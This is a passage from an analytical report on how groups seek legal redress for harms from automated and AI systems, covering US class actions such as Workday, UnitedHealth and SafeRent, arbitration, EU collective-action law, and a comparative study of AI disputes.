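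Workday's two complaints about the evidence have different legal effects. If nobody can show which members the AI scored, that is a good reason to break up the collective, because the members would not know whether they belonged to it. A lack of age data would weaken every member's claim in the same way, which, by the reasoning in Lin's 2025 order, suggests that the members should lose together rather than have separate trials.

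Workday opposes the wider classes by arguing that the three features in dispute came from two different companies, which trained them on different data. The features are Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday also says that each customer sets up the features for itself, and that a court could only decide job by job whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent. The plaintiffs will have to answer these arguments under the stricter test for a class. Dividing the case by feature might help them, but each smaller class would need its own statistics.

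Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Decertification would leave more than 15,000 people free to sue individually, without deciding whether the software discriminates. Few of them could pay for an expert.

### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

Claimants in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* have had more success getting records. The claimants, who are Medicare Advantage patients or the families of patients who have died, say that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to refuse care in nursing facilities after hospital stays. UnitedHealth denies using the program to decide what to cover.

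Federal Medicare law blocked several of the claims. The court allowed those based on the insurance contract, because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that a program took over the work of these staff and physicians, but do not have to prove that the program is inaccurate.

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked to split discovery into two stages. The first would have covered only the eight named plaintiffs and whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in their cases. Expert evidence and records about everyone else would have followed only if the eight plaintiffs' claims survived a motion to end the case without a trial. The split would have saved UnitedHealth money if it won that motion, but the plaintiffs would have had to prove a company-wide practice from eight patients' files.

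Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused UnitedHealth's request to proceed in stages. Elkins noted in the *Order* (2025) that the savings UnitedHealth promised depended on its winning the first stage. If it lost, the plaintiffs would have to go through discovery and the same kind of motion twice. The two sides would also keep arguing over whether documents concerned the class or the merits, when many concerned both. UnitedHealth had already left requests unanswered, saying they were about the class.

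On 9 March 2026, Elkins ruled on the continuing dispute over what to disclose. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs a good deal of information about how the company had used the program, but not the program's contents.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Its design goals, expected benefits, approval and use, and who developed it | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
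| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's records on the program and the board's members, and government investigations of AI in care after hospital | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Staff | Pay, performance and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Money | Expected savings on this care, and documents on buying naviHealth to manage it | Its overall value, revenue and profits |

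Most of the disclosures go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. Elkins cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. The timing suggests a link to the program but does not show who or what made the additional denials. Records of how the company rewarded or disciplined staff could help establish that, for instance if they show that coordinators faced consequences for departing from the program's predictions.

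Elkins also ordered UnitedHealth to identify the people involved in decisions about 300 members of the proposed class, a sample chosen to keep the work manageable. The company had named only the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' cases, and said that thousands of employees had worked on the rest. A person suing alone would have had little claim to the names of people who worked on other members' cases.

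The choice of legal claim limits how far plaintiffs can examine an AI system. Elkins was not persuaded that the withheld source code and data were relevant to a claim for breach of contract. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to prove that staff deferred to nH Predict, but never be able to test whether its predictions were right. Patients who wanted a court to order a more accurate program would probably need a different claim, and federal Medicare law might block that claim.

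The plaintiffs have also chosen a measure of damages that could be calculated for the whole class. Whether a particular patient should have stayed longer in a nursing facility depends on that patient's health. So, as one of two alternatives, they argue that every member paid too much for insurance that lacked the promised review by doctors. In 2026 UnitedHealth responded by seeking permission to add a *filed-rate* defence, which broadly prevents courts from reconsidering prices that a regulator has approved. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that UnitedHealth had known about the overpayment theory since 2023 and raised the defence too late.

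*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and UnitedHealth until 4 March 2027 to respond. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began. Many of the patients are old and seriously ill, so some will not live to see the result.

### A settlement that changed the product

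Tenants in Massachusetts have already obtained changes to a scoring system. SafeRent sells landlords a score meant to predict whether an applicant will be a reliable tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, was turned down for a flat because of a low score, and the management company told her it did not accept appeals. In 2022 Louis and another applicant, Monica Douglas, brought a class action alleging that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic voucher holders. They said the score relied on credit history and other debts but gave no weight to the voucher, which guarantees the landlord a large part of the rent.

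SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, much as Workday says that employers make them. In 2023 a federal judge allowed the main housing discrimination claims against SafeRent to proceed. The company then agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including lawyers' fees, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent did not admit breaking the law.

Under the settlement, SafeRent may not recommend for five years that a landlord accept or decline an applicant who uses a voucher. It also may not show a score for these applicants in its model for affordable housing unless an independent fair-housing organisation has validated the score. These changes apply nationwide, although the payments went only to people in Massachusetts. Landlords still receive the applicant's background information and can reject people for the same reasons as before, so the settlement does not guarantee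 any change in who gets a home.

The claim against SafeRent was easier to bring as a group than Mobley's in one respect, because SafeRent allegedly left the same fact out of the calculation for every voucher holder, so the members could all object to a single design choice. The case settled before trial, and no court decided whether that choice was discriminatory.

### When the law supplies a price and a list

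The authors who sued the AI company Anthropic over pirated books had a much simpler class to define. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that training an AI model on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. The judge then certified a class of copyright owners, and that September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works.

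American copyright law allows *statutory damages*, which a court can award without proof of the actual loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, with a maximum of $150,000 for deliberate infringement. Even at the minimum, Anthropic faced about $360 million for the works in the class, and the theoretical maximum was over $70 billion. The court could identify the works by comparing the pirate libraries' catalogues with copyright registrations. The class covered only works whose owners had registered them in time, which excluded many books.

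Members of the class action against Anthropic did not have to show that its use of their book had reduced their sales. In Mobley's case, by contrast, membership depends on a score that applicants have never seen. Kistler's claim against Eightfold falls between the two. Like the Anthropic case, it relies on statutory damages, and Eightfold's records should show whom it scored, but the statute may not apply.

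### Contracts that forbid group lawsuits

Many people never get as far as certification because they have agreed to *arbitration*, in which a paid arbitrator decides the dispute privately instead of a judge. Companies put arbitration clauses in customer terms and employment contracts, usually with a *class waiver*, a promise not to bring or join a group claim. The Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that states could not generally prohibit these waivers in consumer arbitration, and in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) it upheld them for employees.

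*American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) is especially important for disputes that need an expert. Merchants accused American Express of abusing its market power. They estimated that the economic analysis needed to prove this would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, but one merchant could recover at most about $38,500. The Court enforced the class waiver anyway, reasoning that each merchant still had the right to pursue a claim, even if proving it was not worth the expense. An applicant who needs a statistician to prove a hiring algorithm's bias would face the same problem.

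These clauses can also shrink a group that has already formed. In *Sears v. WellNow Urgent Care* (2024), described in the *Wage & Hour Class And Collective Action Review* (2025), an employer's arbitration agreements reduced the number of workers who could opt in to a collective action. However, a clause is binding only if people had fair notice of it. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to order arbitration in a class action over subscriptions to xAI's chatbot Grok because the notice of the terms on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough.

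Claimants' lawyers have used arbitration clauses against the companies. In consumer and employment contracts, these clauses often require the company to pay most of the fees for each case. In a *mass arbitration*, a law firm files thousands of individual claims at once, so the company owes a large sum before any arbitrator has considered the merits. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with just over 5,000 couriers who said it had wrongly classified them as contractors. The initial fees came to about $9.5 million. DoorDash had asked to delay the arbitrations until a class settlement in another case, and the judge remarked on the irony that it now preferred the class procedure it had denied its workers.

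Mass arbitration restores some bargaining power, but claimants share less than they would in a class action. The law firm can spread the cost of an expert across its clients, yet each client has to prove their own case, usually with less access to the company's records. The hearings are private, and one arbitrator's finding that an algorithm is faulty does not bind the next. The company also faces the same pressure from fees whether the claims are strong or weak. Because the firm has to sign up every client, mass arbitration leaves out people who have not noticed a harm, as an opt-in collective does.

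Companies have responded to mass arbitration in different ways. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause for customers in 2021, after lawyers filed more than 75,000 claims for owners of its Echo speakers, which record what people say to the Alexa assistant. Samsung refused to pay about $4 million in arbitration fees when tens of thousands of people claimed that its phones had unlawfully collected data about their faces. In 2024 a federal appeals court overturned an order requiring Samsung to pay and arbitrate. That year the American Arbitration Association, a leading provider, also began charging companies a single initial fee for a mass filing instead of one for every claim.

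Other companies have rewritten their arbitration clauses so that a few test cases go first and the rest wait. This can save everyone money if the claims depend on the same software, but people near the end of the queue may wait for years. Ticketmaster went further and adopted an arbitration provider whose rules let the results of test cases govern other customers' claims, without giving those customers a say in the test cases. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the arrangement, so the customers could continue their class action in court.

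## Collective data protection and consumer actions in Europe

An American class action usually depends on a law firm that expects to earn a fee. In the European Union, the claimant in a collective case is more often a non-profit organisation, such as a consumer association. Three laws mainly determine what it can do about an automated system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose personal data an organisation uses, the Representative Actions Directive protects consumers, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk.

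### Who can sue, and for whom

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person give a data protection non-profit a *mandate* to act on their behalf by complaining to a regulator, going to court and, if national law allows, claiming compensation. People with the same complaint can therefore share a lawyer, but only once they have noticed the problem and found the non-profit.

Article 80 also lets EU countries decide whether a non-profit can act without a mandate if it believes that someone has violated people's data protection rights. That could help people who have not noticed the violation. But this part of the article does not mention compensation.

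Under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, consumers can only be represented in court by a *qualified entity*, an organisation or public body that an EU country has approved. To sue in another EU country, the entity must be a non-profit, have worked publicly for consumers for at least 12 months, be independent of businesses and publish its sources of funding (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining qualified entity*). There were 88 such entities in October 2026. Spain was the only EU country that had not adopted the directive by September, according to *From collective harm to redress* (2026), a newsletter from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups.

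A qualified entity can ask for an order to stop a practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault. For compensation claims, each country decides how consumers join the case. Most use opt-in, while a few, including the Netherlands and Portugal, use opt-out. The directive requires consumers who live in another country to opt in.

| Route | Who can benefit | What they must do | What they can get |
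|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with a mandate | People whose data the deployer uses | Instruct a non-profit | An order, and money if national law allows |
| GDPR, without a mandate | The same people, if national law allows | Nothing | An order (lawyers disagree about money) |
| Directive, order | Consumers | Nothing | An end to the practice |
| Directive, compensation | Consumers | Opt in, or in some countries not opt out | Money, a refund, a repair or a replacement |

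Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws that qualified entities can enforce. It took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The Representative Actions Directive and the rise of artificial intelligence*, an article by the Irish law firm Matheson. It has limited use so far because the Act's most relevant duties, which concern *high-risk* systems, do not apply yet. These systems include many used in hiring, lending and welfare. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, qualified entities can use the Act mainly against practices it bans, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation.

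### Why orders are easier to get than money

A court asked to order a company to stop a practice mainly has to decide whether the practice is lawful, and one order can protect everybody. Before awarding compensation, the court also has to establish whom the practice harmed, how badly, and whether the breach caused the harm. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must have suffered some harm, although it can be minor.

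The same court approved actions without a mandate from users in *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20). Germany's federation of consumer organisations had sued Facebook over its App Center, where people who started a free game supposedly agreed that the game could collect their data and post on their behalf. In April 2022 the Court ruled that the federation needed neither a mandate nor a specific victim, as long as the practice could affect the rights of identifiable people. The case went back to the Court of Justice once more before Germany's highest civil court ruled for the federation in March 2025. The disputed App Center pages dated from 2012, so getting even an order can take more than a decade.

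A Dutch case allows a more direct comparison because one foundation, ICAM, sought both remedies over the same events. During the COVID-19 pandemic, employees of the municipal health services stole personal data and passed it on. ICAM sued under WAMCA, a Dutch law in force since 2020 that lets an organisation claim damages for a whole group on an opt-out basis. It sought compensation for 6.5 million people whose data might have been stolen, and for a smaller group whose data certainly had been. It also asked the court to declare the defendants liable and to end the breach.

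*Multibillion-euro privacy claim off the table* (2024), by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, explains that the Amsterdam District Court rejected all of ICAM's damages claims at the outset but let its other claims continue. ICAM had not shown a breach affecting the 6.5 million people. The police had identified 1,373 victims, about 80% of whom had already accepted €500 each. ICAM thought there were many more, but gave only six examples.

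Figures for Dutch collective actions as a whole show a similar pattern. *Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), the official evaluation of the law, examined 95 actions. Cases that do not seek damages can qualify for a procedure with fewer conditions, and 55% of the cases under this procedure had finished by the end of April 2025, compared with 21% of the others. The remedy does not explain the whole difference, since the procedure is for non-commercial cases, many of them about matters of public interest. In more than five years, no Dutch court had made a final award of collective damages under the law.

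### Six years of argument over who may sue

In August 2020, a Dutch foundation called The Privacy Collective sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce for a total of €10 billion. It alleged that the companies had used cookies to collect data on about ten million Dutch internet users, combined this with data from other sources and sold the resulting profiles to advertisers. No court has yet considered whether the alleged conduct was unlawful, because under WAMCA judges must first decide whether the organisation is fit to represent the group.

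The Amsterdam District Court ruled in December 2021 that the foundation could not bring the case, partly because it had not shown enough support. The appeal court disagreed in June 2024. It accepted the backing of other organisations and the "likes" that visitors had left on the foundation's website as evidence of support. In its appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court, Salesforce (2024) objected that the foundation had been set up for this one case and had gathered likes with an aggressive advertising campaign.

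The Supreme Court set aside the appeal ruling on 17 July 2026. According to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026), an organisation needs the support of a large enough share of the people it represents. Support from other organisations can count, and people do not have to become members or register. But a court must be able to determine that those who clicked a button belong to the group. The Supreme Court set no minimum percentage, according to Wijn & Stael's *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA* (2026). In ICAM's case, the district court had accepted about 137,000 registrations, or 2% of the group, as enough.

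This requirement partly defeats the purpose of opt-out, because a case can include people who have never heard of the harm only if enough others have heard of it and said they support the claim. The check is still useful because members who do not leave in time lose the right to sue for themselves, so somebody has to make sure the organisation deserves to act for them.

The Hague Court of Appeal must now reconsider whether The Privacy Collective is representative enough. If it is, the case will normally return to Amsterdam, where judges will examine the tracking itself. BEUC reports that Dutch courts of first instance take an average of 554 days to decide whether a collective action can go ahead.

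The foundation could still lose its damages claim because it has no mandate from the ten million users. Van der Kooij and Reus (2022), in *Noot over AVG en collectieve acties*, interpret the Meta ruling as allowing actions without a mandate only within the limits of Article 80, and the relevant part of that article does not mention compensation. *Applied country report the Netherlands* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. The Representative Actions Directive covers breaches of the GDPR, and the Dutch government took this to confirm that collective damages were possible. In 2023 the Amsterdam District Court agreed in a case against TikTok.

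The Court of Justice did not have to decide in the Meta case whether an organisation needs a mandate from the people it represents to claim damages, because the German federation had not asked for money. A Rotterdam court has since asked it that question in a case against Amazon. The Rotterdam judges also asked whether it matters that Dutch law gives people two chances to opt out (Official Journal, *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland*, 2025). The case was still pending in August 2026. If the Court of Justice requires a mandate, opt-out claims for damages under the GDPR will probably be impossible throughout the EU, but organisations could still seek court orders.

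Oracle has meanwhile left the advertising business. A lawyer for The Privacy Collective told Computable, a Dutch technology news site, that the lawsuit might have finally prompted the decision. Falling revenue is a more obvious explanation. The same article cites an estimate by the research firm Forrester that Oracle's advertising revenue had dropped from $2 billion to $300 million in two years.

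### Lloyd v Google

Many privacy claims are for loss of control over personal data, without any financial loss. BEUC describes a study of the 16 collective GDPR actions brought in the Netherlands between 2020 and July 2026, in which claimants sought more than €80 billion in total. The study found that loss of control is difficult to prove for a whole group. The UK Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Lloyd v Google* (2021).

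Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, sued Google in 2017 on behalf of more than four million iPhone users. He alleged that it had bypassed the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser in 2011 and 2012 to track them for advertising. An old English court rule allows one person to sue for everyone with "the same interest", without asking them to sign up. To keep everyone's interest the same, Lloyd asked for a uniform sum for each user and did not try to show how the tracking had affected any individual. At the suggested £750 each, Google would have owed about £3 billion.

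The court unanimously rejected the claim four and a half years after it began. The Data Protection Act 1998, which applied at the time, allowed compensation for financial loss or distress, but not for a breach alone. The judges also thought the amount would depend on what Google had done with each person's data, so someone it had barely tracked might deserve nothing.

Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, suggested that Lloyd could have sued in two stages. A court would first declare, for everyone, whether Google had broken the law, and individuals could then claim their own losses. But a declaration brings no money, and the individual claims would have been too small to pursue separately, so the investor funding Lloyd's case had little reason to pay for the first stage. Judge Lin suggested a similar two-stage split in the Workday case.

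The GDPR covers more than the 1998 Act because it expressly includes non-financial harm, but differences between group members are still an obstacle to collective claims in England. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim for about 1.6 million patients whose hospital records had gone to Google's AI company DeepMind. The claimants relied on a different law, misuse of private information, and the judges again found that members' circumstances varied too much. But Britain has an opt-out procedure for competition claims, which some claimants now use against technology companies.

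People who sue by name have better prospects. Clifford Chance's *Lessons from 2025 rethinking thresholds in privacy class actions* (2026) discusses more than 400 current and former police officers who sued together after a pension administrator posted their benefit statements to old addresses. In 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled that they did not have to prove that a stranger had opened the letters and that a well-founded fear of misuse could be enough. Each officer could describe their own situation, but nobody had done this for the four million people in Lloyd's claim.

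### Drivers who asked for their data

In 2020, drivers took Uber and its Indian rival Ola to court in Amsterdam, mainly to get information. Most worked in Britain, but the companies controlled their data from the Netherlands. Some Uber drivers had lost their accounts after the company's systems linked them to alleged fraud. The App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain and combine their data, supported the cases. The drivers used their individual GDPR rights, so they did not need to show that they represented anyone else.

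The drivers had mixed results in March 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them in April 2023. It found that human staff had played little more than a symbolic part in several of Uber's dismissals, so Uber had to explain how it had reached them. Both companies also had to disclose more about how their systems allocated work and assessed drivers. The court did not accept trade secrecy as a general excuse, and it rejected the argument that drivers were abusing their rights by making requests as part of a union campaign.

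The drivers did not immediately get a proper explanation after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied with part of the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to answer a request for data, but these drivers had waited about three years.

In a separate case, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 French Uber drivers. The complaint reached the Dutch regulator, which fined Uber €10 million in January 2024, partly because it had made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to request their data. The drivers did not have to pay for a lawsuit, but the fine went to the state.

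Both groups of drivers made the most progress in obtaining the records. They knew that they had lost an account or had trouble getting their data, and an organisation could apply what it learned from one request to the next. Drivers who had not taken part still had to request their own data, although the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to adopt by December 2026, gives drivers stronger rights.

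### Groups that exist only in the software

Nikiforov (2026), in *Closing the EU collective redress gap*, argues that some people harmed by AI have no collective way to seek redress. The AI Act repeatedly refers to risks to "persons or groups of persons", and Nikiforov, like Hakkarainen, is mainly concerned with groups that a system creates, for example by labelling people as likely to default on a loan. Membership of such a group can change whenever the system receives new data. Nikiforov examines this problem in the three EU laws.

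Under the GDPR, only data subjects can claim compensation, so the data must at least make them identifiable. The Representative Actions Directive covers only consumers. Nikiforov's summary on the blog Transformative Private Law gives three examples of people it leaves out: workers scored by an employer, students ranked for admission by a university, and welfare recipients flagged for fraud by a system. The AI Act does not fill this gap, because it has no collective procedure of its own and relies on the directive.

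Nikiforov concedes several limits to this argument. If a system never uses data about identifiable people, data protection law may not apply, and a new procedure would not change that. The GDPR does apply once a deployer attaches a group label to an identifiable person. Nikiforov also accepts that organisations can already seek orders that protect everyone affected.

These concessions cover most of the disputes in this report. An employer, bank or welfare office has to know whose application it is rejecting, so the applicant is a data subject even if the system created the group. Nikiforov replies that the law then treats a collective harm as a series of individual ones. That is a reasonable criticism of how courts award compensation, but it does not mean these people cannot challenge the system.

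People also do not always need to be consumers to act collectively. In 2020 three Italian trade unions won a discrimination case in Bologna against the food delivery company Deliveroo. As Hakkarainen explains, its software gave the best shifts to the highest-ranked riders and lowered a rider's ranking without considering why they had missed work, so riders who were sick or on strike could lose out. The unions could sue for the riders under Italian equality law. Dutch groups did not need consumer law to stop SyRI, and WAMCA covers all kinds of claimants. Whether workers or welfare recipients can act collectively therefore depends largely on the country.

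Nikiforov's argument is strongest when a system harms people without identifying them. Suppose the police send more patrols to a neighbourhood because software predicts more crime there. Residents may face more stops and searches even though the software used no data about them. They are not acting as consumers, and the GDPR may not cover the prediction. They could complain to a regulator under the AI Act, but this would not get them compensation.

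Nikiforov proposes letting organisations such as trade unions sue on behalf of people who are not consumers, and extending the use of opt-out actions. Nikiforov also proposes accepting anonymous online support as proof that an organisation is representative, but the Dutch Supreme Court's ruling on likes has made this harder to defend in the Netherlands.

### Rights to evidence

If a system alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, the GDPR entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case (2023) that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that supplies scores therefore cannot always avoid giving this information by arguing, as Workday and SafeRent did in the United States, that its customers make the decisions.

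A phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees wanted something similar when they rejected a list of weights. If a company says the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see.

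Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. It also applies when an official or manager makes the final decision using the system's output, a situation the GDPR right often does not cover. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 covers only certain high-risk systems, so it may be of little use until the postponed rules apply.

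Both rights concern one person's case, so neither provides the group data needed to show a disparity. A qualified entity has a better chance of getting this data, because the Representative Actions Directive lets it ask a court to order the company to disclose more evidence once it has presented what it could reasonably obtain. The entity still has to pay for the analysis. The Portuguese organisation Ius Omnibus has sued Google, Meta, Apple and Sony, and according to an article about its work on Transformative Private Law, it had to reconstruct data flows and commission economic models in several of these cases.

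The revised Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present this evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

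If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption. These rules reduce the claimant's disadvantage in analysing the system, because the manufacturer has to pay for much of the technical work if it wants to win.

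However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A patient could use it if faulty diagnostic software led to the wrong treatment. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so Erin Kistler could not use it for a missed job interview.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU equality law makes the defendant disprove discrimination once a claimant presents facts that suggest it, but those facts may be in the deployer's records. To get them, claimants often have to rely on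 national rules of evidence, which in most EU countries allow much less disclosure than American discovery.

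## Studies that compare many disputes

The court cases described so far show what groups can achieve, but they differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which factors mattered. Pi and colleagues looked for patterns by comparing 43 disputes over AI from around the world. They took some of their cases from two earlier collections assembled for other purposes, in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

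### How the researchers chose the disputes

Pi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports about harm involving AI, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and found 296 results. After an initial check, they combined the relevant results with cases from news coverage and the two earlier collections, then removed duplicates, which left 87 candidates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new kinds of challenger, response or outcome.

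One researcher then recorded who had challenged what, how the organisation responded and how the dispute ended. Two colleagues each checked half of the cases. They disagreed with the first researcher on 12 cases, mostly because they had found additional sources. The three discussed these cases until they agreed. Some inconsistencies remain. For example, the study lists a wage dispute at McDonald's as ending in compensation within a year, but its summary describes the proceedings as ongoing.

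This method is good for finding out what can happen in disputes, but not how often, because once the researchers had seen a few organisations refuse to release records, they had little reason to add similar cases. The sample also includes disputes that have little to do with automated decisions about individuals, such as the Hollywood writers' strike and a hunger strike aimed at Anthropic.

The study also can't show whether groups do better than individuals, because 39 of the 43 disputes involved a campaign group, a union or another organised group. Jake Moffatt, one of the few people who acted alone, won compensation from Air Canada at a Canadian tribunal in 2024 after the airline's chatbot gave incorrect information about discounts for bereaved travellers. But people need a group least in disputes like this one, over an isolated mistake and a small sum.

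Studies of disputes miss everyone who copes with a system without challenging its owner. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collects 96 cases of how people respond to harm from algorithms. In one, Chinese food delivery workers ignored the platform's suggested routes and used shortcuts they knew.

### Six ways organisations respond

Pi and colleagues found that organisations usually resisted, and they grouped the responses into six kinds. Each kind mainly obstructs one or two stages of a challenge, though Pi and colleagues did not make this link themselves.

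| Response | Example | Stages it obstructs | What a pooled body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot "a separate legal entity" | Reaching a forum, winning a remedy | Find out who built, sold and used the system, and pursue more than one of them |
| Denying harm | The robotaxi company Cruise at first did not tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian | Noticing, analysing | Collect similar cases and test the system |
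| Restricting challenges | São Paulo claimed that face recognition on its metro was exempt from data protection law | Reaching a forum | Pay for the legal argument, or try another forum |
| Defending the system | Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | Analysing, winning a remedy | Hire an expert, or argue that the procedure was unfair |
| Secrecy | Confidentiality agreements stopped officials in Peculiar, Missouri, from telling residents about a planned data centre | Getting records | Seek a court order, or combine what members know |
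| Concession and delay | Amazon appealed against a €32 million French fine for monitoring warehouse staff and continued the practice | Winning a remedy, having it carried out | Monitor the organisation and go back to court |

Pooling should help most against denials of harm, because an organisation can dismiss one complaint as a mistake more easily than a hundred similar ones. It can also help against secrecy. A woman in Indiana who had defeated a similar project shared her campaign materials with the residents of Peculiar, and in October 2024 the town removed data centres from its list of permitted land uses.

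Restrictions on who can sue are harder for a group to overcome, because it cannot give its members a legal right they lack. It can still pay a lawyer to argue that a restriction, such as a class waiver, does not apply.

Delay favours the side that can keep going longer, so a permanent organisation is better placed than a group that breaks up after a settlement. In Idaho, the civil liberties lawyers were still pursuing the state over its disability budgets in March 2025, when a court held the state in contempt and appointed an official to supervise it.

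An organisation that resists a challenge may be right. Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work", not face recognition, after officers wrongly arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant. Pi and colleagues accept that such explanations are sometimes valid. Their categories describe only how organisations respond, so a collective body still has to work out whether a response is true.

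### Five factors behind the results

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that seemed to influence how disputes ended:

- whether people could point to a clear harm and show who had caused it
- whether they formed a coalition and attracted public attention
- how much it would cost the organisation to give in, and whether it had an alternative to the system
- whether anyone had the power to enforce a decision against it
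- whether the challengers presented the problem as an isolated case, a wider pattern or an unfair procedure

Disputes ended fastest when several of these factors were favourable. In August 2020, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of British students' A-level grades, which universities use for admission. After protests and legal threats, the government switched to teachers' grades within days. Later that year, an algorithm at Stanford's hospital left frontline doctors out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, and the hospital also reversed course within days. In both cases the harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible and people could take over the decision.

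Coalitions achieved much less when they asked for something that threatened an organisation's main interests. Thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but the pause did not happen. Google employees have protested since 2021 against the company's cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, but the contract does not allow Google to withdraw because of a boycott.

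Pi and colleagues conclude from comparisons like these that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. In particular, a strong coalition cannot replace enforcement powers. They add that proof of harm matters most early in a dispute, and enforcement matters most after a court has ruled or an organisation has promised to change.

In the exam and vaccine cases, both organisations gave in before anyone forced them to, which suggests that enforcement powers are essential mainly when an organisation would rather resist than change. Circular reasoning is also a risk, because researchers who already know that a campaign failed may be more likely to judge that enforcement was weak.

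### Anthropic paid, Clearview did not

Pi and colleagues support their conclusion about enforcement by contrasting the case of Clearview AI with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Clearview, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and charges police forces to search them. Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021) reported on an early campaign against it. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined the company a total of €95.7 million. It has largely avoided paying, arguing that European law does not apply to a company with no office or customers there.

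Pi and colleagues say that both disputes involved well-documented harm and active coalitions, and that the difference was access to a forum that could enforce its decisions. But their detailed record of the Anthropic case lists only affected individuals as challengers, so the coalitions may not have been comparable. The writers who sued Anthropic also had a statute that set damages for each book, and Anthropic was much richer than the other company and was sued in its own country. The European fines would have gone to governments, not to the people in the photographs. With so many differences, these two cases alone cannot show that enforcement powers decided the results.

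Clearview's record in other places is a better test because the company is the same. In Illinois, where a state law lets people sue over the use of their biometric data, the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview. The company argued that the law did not apply because it was based in New York, but the court disagreed. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses across the United States. This supports Pi and colleagues' conclusion, since campaigners made more progress where a court had power over the company.

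Canada is a partial exception. Clearview stopped offering its service there in July 2020 while privacy commissioners were investigating it, although the federal commissioner could not fine it. The withdrawal did not include deleting Canadians' photographs. Clearview's customers included the national police, whom Canadian authorities could investigate directly. Campaigners who cannot reach a supplier may therefore still be able to pressure its customers.

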